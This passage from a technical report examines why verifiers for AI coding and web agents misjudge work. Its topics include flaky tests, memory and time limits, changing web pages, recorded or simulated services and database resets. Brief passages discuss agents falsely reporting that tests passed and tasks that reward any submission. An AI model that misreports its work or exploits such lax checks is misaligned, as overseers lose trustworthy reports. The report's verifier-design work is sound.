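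All these figures assume that runs are independent, but runs on the same machine often aren't. The Python study observed that when the infrastructure was at fault, every run on a machine would fail over a short period. It split the 200 fixed-order runs of each test into ten batches of 20, several hours apart and on different machines. It attributed the variation to the project if a test's results varied within a batch, and to the infrastructure if they varied only between batches.

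A training team can copy this design at no extra cost, since it changes only where and when the runs happen. Running everything on one lightly loaded machine can miss most flaky tests. The Python study cites a company where 100 local reruns reproduced the flakiness of only 44 of 315 tests that had been flaky in its automated testing.

### What a seed can and cannot fix

Software produces most of its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a *seed*. With the same seed, a test gets the same data every time. PyTorch's *Flaky Test Resolution Guide*, written for the reinforcement-learning library TorchRL, warns that developers often set the seed too late or miss one of the sources of random numbers. NumPy, PyTorch and a simulated environment each need their own seed. Resetting the seeds before every test is also safer than setting them once at the start, because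 otherwise the numbers one test receives depend on how many the earlier tests used.

Hashing is another source of randomness in Python. Python orders the items in a set using a number computed from each item, called a hash. Since version 3.3, it has varied the hashes of text each time it starts, as a security measure, so a test that expects a set's items in a certain order can pass in one run and fail in the next. Setting the variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` before Python starts makes the hashes repeatable. It doesn't affect the order in which the operating system lists files, which caused one test in the Python study to fail because it expected `a.txt` to come before `b.txt`.

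Test order matters when tests share state, such as a global setting or a database. In the Python study, 3,168 tests failed because an earlier test had changed the shared state, and 738 failed unless an earlier test had set it up. A fixed order hides both problems only while the list of tests stays the same. Coding agents often add tests, so the verifier should run only its own list.

Parallel workers can bring the problem back. Many test tools give the next test to whichever worker is free, so the order of tests on each worker depends on how fast they run. Assigning each test to a fixed worker avoids this, and giving each worker its own ports and temporary folders stops the workers from interfering with each other.

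Seeds don't control timing. *Flaky failures*, a documentation page for Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates test inputs, lists thread scheduling and network timing among the common sources of flakiness. One test in the Python study failed because it took 201.15 milliseconds and its limit was 200. Another checked a job scheduled for every five minutes, and failed if the test ran within a second of the next job. Such tests need a longer time limit or a simulated clock, while Qiskit's rounding failures needed a looser comparison.

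Adding randomness can help find faults in code that uses threads. For *FlakyGuard* (2025), a tool that repairs flaky tests at Uber, engineers ran each test 1,000 times to capture a failure, using a setting that randomises when execution switches between threads.

A fixed seed can also make a test fail correct work. Suppose a test compares a shuffled list with the exact order that the reference fix produces under seed 42. Another correct fix that draws one extra random number before the shuffle will produce a different order and fail every time. Rerunning the reference fix won't expose the problem, because that fix always passes.

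The remedy is to vary the seed and the test order while validating a task, and to fix them only for grading. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) validated their training tasks by running the reference fix three times under different seeds and shuffled orders, and dropped 6.8% of candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench. Varying the seed exposes tests that depend on a lucky one, so fixing it later for grading makes the remaining tests repeatable without hiding that fault.

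### Keeping the agent's own randomness

A language model normally chooses each piece of its output at random, picking more likely pieces more often. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats this variation as a feature of agents that tests must accommodate, whereas engineers usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Training depends on this variation. In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt were the same, every reward would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing.

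The same comparison makes noise in the environment harmful. If a flaky test fails one attempt in a group of eight correct ones, the average reward is 7/8, so the failed attempt gets a score of −7/8 and the others get +1/8 each. Without the flaky test, all eight scores would be zero. The agent therefore learns only noise from this group, and the strongest training signal penalises a correct attempt.

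Li and colleagues rewind an attempt to an earlier step, let the agent try a different action and carry on, and then credit the original action with the difference in final reward. Their method needs randomness in the agent's choices but not in the environment, which must behave the same way in both branches. To test how much a changing environment matters, they replaced the output of 10% of the replayed steps with one picked at random from recorded reruns. The trained model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 36.2% to 34.8%. The size of the effect is uncertain because they trained only one model per setting, and scores in their main experiments varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between seeds.

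It is also hard to make an agent repeat itself. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token, the standard deviation of the scores was over 1.5 points. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text.

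Running an agent again is a poor way to measure a verifier's noise, because a different verdict may come from a change in the agent's behaviour or the environment. Saving the files the agent left behind and running the verifier on them repeatedly gives a cleaner measurement, since any disagreement then comes from the verifier and its environment.

### Voting over repeated runs

Some flakiness will remain after all this, so a team may run the verifier several times on each solution and combine the results. According to Ziftci and Cavalcanti, developers at Google can label a test as flaky, and the company's test system then runs it several times and counts it as passed if any run passes. Stricter rules require a majority of the runs, or all of them, to pass.

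Each rule trades off penalising correct solutions against accepting wrong ones. Suppose a correct solution fails the suite with probability f in any one run, and a wrong solution passes with probability s. Over k runs, the any-pass rule penalises the correct solution with probability fᵏ and accepts the wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For the all-pass rule, these probabilities are 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ and sᵏ. A majority of three runs penalises the correct solution with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³ and accepts the wrong one with probability 3s²(1 − s) + s³.

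The next table applies the rules to the suite of 200 tests that each fail 0.1% of the time. The wrong solution has a timing bug that one test catches in 70% of runs. The last column ignores noise in the other tests.

| Rule | Correct solution penalised | Wrong solution accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 18.1% | 30% |
| All three runs must pass | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Any of three runs may pass | 0.6% | 65.7% |
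| Majority of three runs of the suite | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Majority of three for each test | 0.06% | 21.6% |

The all-pass rule suits validating tasks, where any failure of the reference fix is a reason to look closer. When used to reward agents, it penalises correct work far more often than a single run does. The any-pass rule nearly removes these false penalties, but it would accept the timing bug about two-thirds of the time, so it does little to train agents to write code that works reliably. TorchRL's guide treats a flaky test as a sign of a flaky feature for a similar reason.

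Taking the majority separately for each test rejects far fewer correct solutions than taking it for the whole suite. With per-test majorities, the suite rejects a correct solution only if the same test fails at least twice, which is very unlikely when each test fails once in 1,000 runs. A suite-wide majority can reject it when two different tests fail once each.

Rerunning tests only when they fail takes less compute, and *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* suggests that few reruns are necessary. For most flaky tests whose failures don't depend on test order, one rerun after a failure has at least a 95% chance of passing. But accepting a later pass is equivalent to the any-pass rule and produces the same false acceptances. None of the rules helps much if the repeated runs share a busy machine and fail together, or if the failure is constant, as when a solution always runs out of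 memory.

Checks of an agent's report that tests passed should use the agent's own log rather than a vote among reruns. If an agent truthfully reported that the suite in the table passed, a check based on one fresh run would mark the report false 18% of the time. Without a log, one pass in several reruns shows that the agent could have seen what it reported, but accepting this evidence will also let through some agents that never ran the tests.

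### Quarantine and what it costs

The other way to handle an unreliable test is to quarantine it, which means taking it out of the reward and keeping a record for later repair. A team needs a rule for when to do this. TorchRL's dashboard, for example, flags a test if it failed in 5% to 95% of recent runs, with at least three runs and two failures. The range is meant to exclude tests that someone has probably fixed (below 5%) and tests that are simply broken (above 95%).

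These thresholds are reasonable for pointing developers to the worst tests, but they are too loose for tests that determine a reward. Ten independent tests that each fail 4% of the time would not appear on the dashboard, but together they would reject a correct solution 34% of the time. More than half of Qiskit's flaky tests failed at most 0.1% of the time, far below the lower threshold.

PyTorch's guide forbids developers from skipping a flaky test. They have to repair the underlying feature and then show that the test passes 20 times in a row. A test that still has a 5% failure rate would pass all 20 runs by chance 36% of the time. The guide advises 30 to 50 runs for rarer failures, but its formula gives 59 runs for 95% confidence at a 5% failure rate.

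A training team can rarely repair thousands of other people's projects, so it usually has to drop either the test or the whole task. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a lighter replacement for containers, but some tests in SWE-bench Verified failed in it because of network restrictions or package differences that they couldn't easily resolve. For six tasks and two repositories, they excluded only the affected tests. For nine other tasks with many failures, they ignored the failures and counted the task as passed.

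They then graded solutions from two models in both the original containers and their own system. Their system never rejected a solution that the containers had accepted. Out of 500 tasks, it accepted 7 extra solutions from the smaller model and 11 from the larger one, and the excluded checks explained every case. Dropping those checks had removed the false penalties but introduced false acceptances. In an evaluation, nine tasks that always pass can shift the score by at most 1.8 points. In training, such a task would reward anything the agent submitted.

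For their training data, Yuan and colleagues kept only the tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 of the roughly 50,000 in SWE-smith, a collection of artificially introduced bugs. They note that the rest may well be solvable with more setup. Dropping a task produces no wrong rewards, but it changes what the agent practises. Qiskit's flaky tests were concentrated in a few components, with 13 each in the parts for quantum information and circuit synthesis. A team that discarded every task with a flaky test would lose mostly numerical code from Qiskit, and might lose code that uses threads or the network from other projects.

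Dropping the flaky test is enough only if the remaining tests can detect the bug. To check this, a team can remove the test and do a *no-edit run*, in which the verifier grades the untouched task and must fail it. If the untouched task passes, the flaky test was the only one that detected the bug, and the team has to repair the test or drop the task.

New tests can start in quarantine. An engineer commenting on the Google Testing Blog (2016) described a system that ran every new test in a loop for a week before its result could block work. Deciding when a test should leave quarantine is harder. Ziftci and Cavalcanti point out that when developers move flaky tests into an optional suite, somebody has to check by hand which ones have become stable, and real failures get lost among the flaky ones.

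Kim and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent record of each flaky test, with its failure rate and the releases it affected, because 52 of their 62 tests were flaky in more than one release. They found 21 flaky tests in the version of Qiskit before 0.45.2, none in 0.45.2 and 18 in the version after. A team that had emptied its quarantine after 0.45.2 would soon have had to fill it again.

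## Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment: memory and time limits as a cause of failure

A verifier with no flaky tests can still fail correct work if the container runs short of memory or time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured this effect in an engineering post, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). While setting up the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the company noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

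### Six resource settings

Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task has a recommended amount of processor capacity and memory. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same tasks, with the same surrounding software, under six resource settings. The strictest (1x) killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no cap. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's post, lists the settings in between as 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 5x.

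| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell at every step. The 2-point figure is the 6-point gap minus the gain of almost 4 points above 3x. Given the significance test, the gap is unlikely to be only the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

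Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points and success rose by 2 points, a rise too small to distinguish from zero. If the rise were real, it would mean that about half of the prevented crashes became successes, but Anthropic's data showed that most of the runs that crashed at 1x were never on course for a correct solution. Even a small loss matters for a verifier. If the success rate at 3x were 60%, losing 2 points at 1x would mean that the strict limit penalised about 3% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

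Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented error had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from attempts that would otherwise have failed for other reasons. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run subprocesses and test suites that needed more of it. Anthropic therefore concludes that extra resources mainly remove spurious failures up to roughly 3x, and also make the tasks easier beyond that.

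One task, `bn-fit-modify`, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, which works when there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory.

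Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It also ran the experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Scores rose by only 1.54 points when memory went from 1x to 5x, presumably because those tasks need less memory.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Two numbers control a container's memory: the *guaranteed amount*, which the system reserves for the container on a machine, and the *kill limit*, at which the operating system kills it. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so a container could be killed for exceeding that amount even briefly. The company that hosts the sandboxes for the official leaderboard allowed temporary excesses, which explains why the scores differed.

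Suppose a task recommends 2 GB of memory, and an agent has fixed the bug correctly but needs 2.1 GB for one second to run the project's tests. If the reserved memory and the kill limit are both 2 GB, the attempt is killed during the final test run. Raising the kill limit to 6 GB lets the attempt finish, and the machine still has to reserve only 2 GB.

Short spikes like this are normal for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded memory use every second in 144 attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, with no limits applied. The agent software used about 185 MB at rest, and bursts above that lasted one or two seconds. In the most extreme attempt, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. A kill limit near the average would have ended the attempt, while reserving enough memory for the peak throughout would have left over 90% of it unused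 on average.

With one of the two models, 98.5% of the large spikes came while a tool was running, and test runs caused bigger spikes than reading files or using version control. Agents often ran the same tests repeatedly, which in the worst case left 502 MB of memory unreleased. Zheng and colleagues warn that a memory limit high enough for the first test run may kill the fifth.

A tight memory limit could penalise the agents that test their work most thoroughly, and training under that limit could teach them to test less. This is an inference from how agents use memory. Anthropic's experiment measured evaluation scores, not reward during training, so it can't show how much a tight limit changes what an agent learns.

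Linux also has a soft memory limit, which slows processes down instead of killing them. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that a system built on soft limits avoided out-of-memory crashes but took far longer to finish its tasks. Processor limits slow processes too. Either kind of limit can turn a shortage of resources into a timeout, so a team that raises only the hard memory limit, at which processes are killed, may see timeouts instead of crashes.

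A training team should record both memory numbers for every task, along with the time limits, for example:

```
memory_guaranteed_mb = 2048
memory_kill_mb       = 6144
cpus                 = 2
agent_timeout_s      = 3600
verifier_timeout_s   = 900
```

A team that records resource limits should also check that the system enforces them. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage changing workloads, each container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but nothing stopped it from using more. If a later team enforced the recorded limit, attempts that used to succeed could start to fail.

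The multiplier of three applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0's recommendations and may be wrong for other tasks. Anthropic's general advice is to set the kill limit so that scores at that limit and at the guaranteed amount differ by no more than noise. That standard suits a leaderboard, but a training team can also examine the killed attempts directly by rerunning the affected tasks with a higher limit and counting how many attempts then succeed.

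### Choosing time limits

Timeouts end far more attempts than memory limits do. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower with one harness than with another. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time, the gap shrank to 5 points, so most of it came from differences in speed.

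For *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon removed both the memory limits and the agents' time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores typically rose by 5 to 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.9% to 83.1%, but the older Sonnet 4.0 went only from 41.8% to 42.5%. Most of the gain came from a few tasks on which agents repeatedly ran out of time.

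Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports a score of 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a kill limit of 3x and the original time limits. With four-hour limits and the repaired tasks, the score was 92.1%. Because the time limits and the tasks both changed, the difference can't be attributed to the longer limits alone.

An agent can also run out of time after finishing the work, perhaps while it is rechecking the result. Terminal-Bench grades the agent's files as they stand when time runs out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts in Buchanan and colleagues' data passed. A pipeline that gave every timeout a zero would have penalised those passing runs.

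Buchanan and colleagues based the limits on what the reference solution and the verifier needed when they ran. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times that requirement, or to the value nearest the task author's original proposal. For example, if the reference solution takes 400 seconds, the time limit should be at least 600. They considered tuning the limits separately for each task but decided this would take too many runs and add another subjective choice.

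For an agent, this rule gives only a minimum. A reference solution runs a known series of commands, while an agent has to read the code, try things and wait for its model to respond. The same agent's run time can also vary widely on one task. Zheng and colleagues ran a task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Under the Terminal-Bench 2.1 release note (2026), a task's resources are too small if any valid approach, whether the reference solution or a leading model's, can't finish consistently. A better limit for the agent would therefore be based on the run times of many successful attempts, collected under a generous limit so that slow ones are included.

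A time limit can also count delays the agent doesn't control. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the container and the agent software took 31% to 48% of the total time, and the model's reasoning took another 40% to 45%. Under a fixed time limit, a slower model server leaves the agent time for fewer steps, which is why Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on its production service. A training team can start the clock once the container is ready, pause it while the agent waits for the model, and separately limit how much text the model generates.

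The verifier needs its own time limit. Its run time is easier to predict than the agent's because it runs the same tests each time, although they may take longer if a correct solution is slower than the reference. According to *A²E* (2026), the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from 600 to 12,000 seconds for agents and from 360 to 12,000 seconds for verifiers, so a single limit would suit few tasks.

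The simplest policy is to set a limit that agents almost never reach. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample headroom and then choosing settings that didn't affect the scores. They gave agents eight hours on every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Such a long limit is less practical in training, where one stuck attempt could occupy a sandbox for eight hours and delay the next update. The maintainers also require new runs whenever the agent's resources change, because old and new results are no longer comparable. A training team would likewise need to remeasure its false-penalty rate after such a change.

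### Testing under the load of training

Evaluation teams can keep their machines lightly loaded. *TerminalWorld* (2026), another benchmark of command-line tasks, ran most agents on only four tasks at a time to limit the load on one machine. Training often requires running far more tasks at once. Harbor, which now runs Terminal-Bench, was designed partly for training, and Terminal-Bench (2025) describes the need to run thousands of cloud containers simultaneously.

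A time limit that is long enough when a task runs alone can be too short when several tasks run at once. Gupta and colleagues observed that tasks on the same machine share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly every Terminal-Bench task needs. Suppose a reference solution takes 400 seconds when run alone, including 100 seconds of downloads. If eight sandboxes share the connection equally and download at the same time, the downloads take 800 seconds and the whole run takes 1,100. Every attempt, including the reference solution, would then exceed the 600-second limit from the earlier example.

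A machine can run out of memory if many sandboxes reach their peak use at the same time. For example, a machine with 128 GB can host 64 sandboxes with a guarantee of 2 GB each. If each sandbox uses 0.2 GB at rest and sometimes spikes to 4 GB, 31 would have to spike at once to exhaust the machine. This would almost never happen if the spikes were brief and independent. But the attempts in a GRPO group often start together, and they may install the same packages at about the same time. Spreading them across machines or staggering their starts reduces the risk.

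A team can test for both problems by running the reference solutions in as many simultaneous sandboxes as it plans to use in training, then comparing the results with runs of each solution alone. A task that fails only under load needs more capacity or looser limits. The team should compare run times and peak memory as well as passes and failures, since a solution that finishes just inside its limit will probably fail under heavier load.

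Reference solutions don't call a model, so the team also needs to run real agents at different times of day to see how a busy model server affects results. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its model service, but it hadn't measured the effect formally. Some sandboxes will still fail once training starts, as happened with KAT-Coder and LEGO-RL.

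### When a limit is part of the task

One reasonable objection is that agents should learn to work within limits, because real computers have finite memory and users don't want to wait all day. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs faster, counts running out of memory or time as the agent's failure. It continued or replaced runs that infrastructure faults had interrupted, including 215 in which calls to the model kept failing, instead of scoring them. Anthropic also considers it legitimate to test strategies that use few resources or many, as long as the score is reported with the limits that applied.

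The objection is right about limits that the agent knows and can plan for. *AOS-Bench* states in its prompt that the container has four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and the Terminal-Bench 3.0 team tells agents how long they have. An agent that knows it has 2 GB of memory and installs packages that need 3 GB has made a mistake and should be penalised. If the agent wasn't told about the limit, installing the standard packages was sensible, and the limit works like a hidden test that demands one particular solution.

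An agent also can't plan for what other sandboxes on the machine are doing. If it stays within its own memory limit but the machine runs out of memory, any penalty is false. The exit code doesn't show whether the agent exceeded its limit or the machine was overloaded, because Linux normally reports 137 whenever it forcibly kills a process. The team therefore also has to log the container's memory use and kill limit to distinguish the two cases.

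## BrowseComp-Plus and fixed copies of outside services

A verifier can reject a correct answer if the web page the agent used has since changed, and giving the agent more memory or time doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent correctly reports that an online shop sells a lamp for 49 dollars. If the shop raises the price to 54 dollars before the verifier opens the page, the verifier marks the report as false. Search results and hotel availability also change. SWE-rebench V2 could store a project's packages in its image, but no team can store the whole web, so a team has to copy the part its tasks need and decide what happens when an agent asks for anything else.

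Tasks on live sites can also become impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Of the 23 from AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, 5 had failed because the task was broken. In one, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA (a test that blocks automated visitors) from another. *Web$hell* (2026) left out questions from a different live benchmark because their pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer.

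### How BrowseComp-Plus was built and checked

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 research questions that take a lot of searching but have short, checkable answers. It doesn't include the web pages that support those answers, so agents normally search the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ties 830 of the questions to a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that has its own search tool.

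BrowseComp-Plus first gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which looked for pages supporting each clue in the question. The researchers downloaded those pages and dropped any question whose pages they couldn't all get. Annotators then marked the passage that justified each clue and confirmed that the evidence was enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours.

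| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
| o3 supplied supporting pages | 1,142 |
| Every page could be downloaded | 1,005 |
| Annotators confirmed the evidence | 830 |

Searching would be too easy if the collection held only supporting pages. BrowseComp-Plus therefore used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler searches, and added the pages that Google returned for them. The average question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors.

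The team also ran a test that resembles a reference-fix run. They gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question at once, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators checked the questions it got wrong and confirmed that the documents contained the answers.

This test shows that the evidence is in the collection, but not that an agent can reach it. To save money, the search tool returns five documents at a time and only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contains it. An agent that reports finding no answer to one of these questions may be accurately describing what it could see. Adding a tool that reads whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

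With the documents fixed, a team can repeat a search months later or change one component while keeping the others the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a traditional keyword search, and 70.1% with the search model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the live web, a difference like this could have come from a change the search company made. GPT-4.1 still grades the agent's answer by comparing it with the stored one, so fixing the documents doesn't remove GPT-4.1's grading errors.

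A search tool of this kind always returns the five closest documents in its collection, even if none is relevant. An agent can therefore truthfully report that it found nothing on a subject that the live web covers well, so a claim check has to treat that report as a statement about the collection.

To test whether the collection was too small, Chen and colleagues expanded it to about 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size. The comparisons between systems changed little, but they ran only two agents on the larger collection, and neither scored above 11% on either collection. When scoring retrieval, they counted every added page as irrelevant because nobody had labelled it, although some may have held useful evidence. A reward for finding the labelled documents would therefore penalise an agent that found the same fact elsewhere.

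Larger collections now exist. *CORE* (2026) uses both the original 100,195 documents and a version of the benchmark with 553 million. The larger version keeps a question only if its collection supports every step of the reasoning. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes local search and page-reading tools for training, which run over about 32 million stored pages. Agents called these tools 73.2 million times during one reinforcement-learning run, and each search took about a tenth as long as an online one.

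### Copies of websites

Agents that log in, fill in forms and place orders need a working site. *WebArena* (2023) provides several, including a shop and a forum, built from open-source software and filled with data from real sites. These sites run in the team's own containers, so no outside company can change a page or block the agent.

Because the copy is a working program, it can answer requests that nobody tried while building it, such as a new search of the shop's catalogue. Links to other sites are harder to control. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), agents on a copy of Reddit left for the public internet on 1% to 2% of their steps. Blocking outside traffic keeps the results repeatable, but the agent sees an error when it requests a blocked page. The team therefore has to make sure no task needs that page.

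Building such copies by hand is slow. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced copies of 244 real sites. A builder agent explores the original site, records what each action does and writes a working copy. A separate verifier then compares a frozen version of the copy with the recorded evidence. When the verifier finds a fault, the builder repairs the copy if the evidence shows what should have happened. Otherwise, the system checks the real site again. This second check was useful because the builder's own checks had passed in 219 of 229 cases, while the verifier found faults in 39.

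A copied site can look right and still behave wrongly. On five sites that another team had copied with human help, the automatic copies looked more like the originals but passed only 63.3% of the interaction tests, compared with 76.7% for the other team's copies. If a button in a copy does nothing, an agent may truthfully report that it couldn't complete an order. A team should therefore test every action a task could reasonably involve, not just those in its own solution.

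Copies can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* covers only 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the other 23 need a copy of Wikipedia that could no longer be downloaded. Keeping a site unchanged also doesn't correct a faulty check. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena had wrongly rejected 5 of the 23 failed attempts in their audit, even though its sites hadn't changed. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum but was marked as failing.

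### Recorded network responses

Another approach is to record the traffic between a browser and a real site and play it back later. *Weblica* (2026) stores each response under the request that produced it. A simple lookup would often fail, because many requests contain values that change on every visit:

```
recorded:  /flights?to=LIS&date=2026-07-14&session=8f3a
replayed:  /flights?to=LIS&date=2026-07-14&session=c071
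```

These two requests are for the same page, so Weblica's rules remove values like the session number before comparing the requests. If there is still no match, the system tries progressively looser rules. It also returns made-up responses to requests that don't affect the task, such as those from visitor-tracking software.

Loose matching is risky when a check depends on the details. If a rule ignored the date in the example, the agent would see another day's flights and report them accurately, and the verifier would mark the report wrong. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter replay server, which shows an error if it lacks something the page needs. For training, an error is usually better than a near match, because the team can log the error and leave the attempt out of the reward, while a wrong page would go unnoticed.

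Weblica keeps a recording only if an agent can complete the task with it, which left about 15,600 tasks. As with the store of Go packages described earlier, another correct route may need something that nobody recorded. Recordings also work poorly for tasks that change a site's data, because the stored response to "show my basket" won't include what the agent has added. *MintAct* (2026) uses Weblica's recordings as one of its sources of environments, but its reinforcement-learning tasks all run on synthetic sites, which can track such changes.

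### Stored and simulated tools

Many agents call outside services through an *API*, an interface meant for programs. ToolBench tested agents on a large collection of public APIs, but Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found that only 44.4% of their calls still succeeded. Agents' scores dropped a lot when the researchers deliberately made some of the working tools fail. Their replacement handles each call in four steps:

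1. It looks for the same call, with the same arguments, in a store of about 165,000 earlier responses.
2. If the call isn't there, it tries the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the documentation and up to five real examples.
4. It saves the response, so the next identical call gets the same one.

A saved response is repeatable but can still be wrong. The second step can mix information from different dates, and the third can invent a price or a telephone number. An agent that repeats an invented price has accurately reported what it received, but a check against the real service would mark the answer wrong.

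Simulated services can also lose track of changes. A language model might confirm a cancellation and then include the cancelled booking in its next list. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives inconsistent state and invented content as reasons to use executable services instead. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaces the general-purpose simulator with a model trained on real API calls, which should make individual responses more realistic. Even so, simulation is safer for looking things up than for making bookings or payments.

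The stored responses in *MTA-Agent* (2026) come partly from the agent's own attempts in early training and cover five tools, including web search and image search. An agent will probably phrase its searches differently as training continues, so a store like this may cover fewer of its calls over time. A team can monitor this by logging the share of calls that have no stored response.

### Restoring the database and the clock

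For bookings and payments, a team can run real software on a small database and restore the database before every attempt. Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this for customer-service tasks. It gives each attempt the same starting records and a separate session, so attempts can't share database rows or cached results (Li, Ko and colleagues, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). The agent can use only the tools provided, and an invalid call can return an error.

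After the attempt, ThinkingBox works out what changed and runs m checks, each of which gives 0 or 1. The reward is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

The agent can take any route to the right final records, but one faulty check is enough to reject correct work.

An incomplete reset can wrongly raise or lower rewards. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* identifies six successes that agents owed to changes already present on the sites. Correct work can also be failed. If one attempt buys the last lamp in stock and the next agent truthfully reports that the lamp has sold out, a verifier expecting an order fails that agent. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), WebArena's containers need a reset before each new agent evaluation. Training needs more frequent resets because every rollout must start from a clean state. *OS-Omni* (2026) adds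 a useful precaution by verifying the starting state after each reset, before the agent takes control.

The computer's clock also needs to match the restored records. A hotel booking for "next Friday" makes no sense if the database ends in June and the clock is set to November. The banking app in *OS-Omni* always uses 1 June 2026 as today's date, so a transfer scheduled for 3 June is always in the future.

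*ProgramDistill* (2026) shifts the clock by a constant amount rather than stopping it, because a stopped clock would break anything that waits for time to pass, such as a timeout. If the team recorded a task on 3 March 2026 and replays it on 20 November, the application's clock runs 262 days behind but advances at the normal speed. The server, the database and the browser all need the same shift. Otherwise the browser might offer a date that the server rejects as already past. Shifting the clock doesn't create new data, so an agent that asks about a date beyond the stored calendar will still find nothing.

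### Judging a report against what the agent received

*AgentSWE* judges a report against the agent's own records. To do the same for outside services, a team has to save each response the agent receives. In the lamp example, software outside the agent's control would save the 14:02 page, and the claim check would compare the reported price with it.

The closest documented system is *WebArena-Verified*, a revision of WebArena by the software company ServiceNow. Each attempt leaves one file with the agent's structured report and another with a log of the browser's network traffic. In the report, the agent states what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and what it found, and can give a specific reason for failure, such as missing permission. The evaluator needs only these files, so a team can regrade an old attempt without starting the sites. The evaluator treats "Jan" and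 "January" as the same month, which removes one cause of false penalties. It also records checksums of its own code and of the tasks.

*WebArena Verified*, the paper on the revision, reports that auditing all 812 tasks and replacing the old checks cut false negatives by about 11% for the agent tested. However, the evaluator compares retrieved information with a stored reference answer. It uses the address, type and status of each request in the traffic log. A check on the lamp's price would also need the response's content, and perhaps a screenshot if the page calculates the price in the browser.

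For an action, the check needs the final state as well. In an example from Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special-requests field was empty. For a report that "the room is booked", the two kinds of evidence can combine in four ways:

| What the agent received | Final database | Judgement of the report |
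|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Booking exists | True |
| Confirmation | No booking | Truthful about what the agent saw; look for a fault in the service or a later change |
| No confirmation | Booking exists | Correct, but the agent had no evidence for it |
| No confirmation | No booking | False |

A check of the final state alone gets the second row wrong. As in the *FeatureArc* example, the team should withhold only the reward for the work. This doesn't excuse an agent that ignored a later error message, so the check should use the most recent relevant response before the report.

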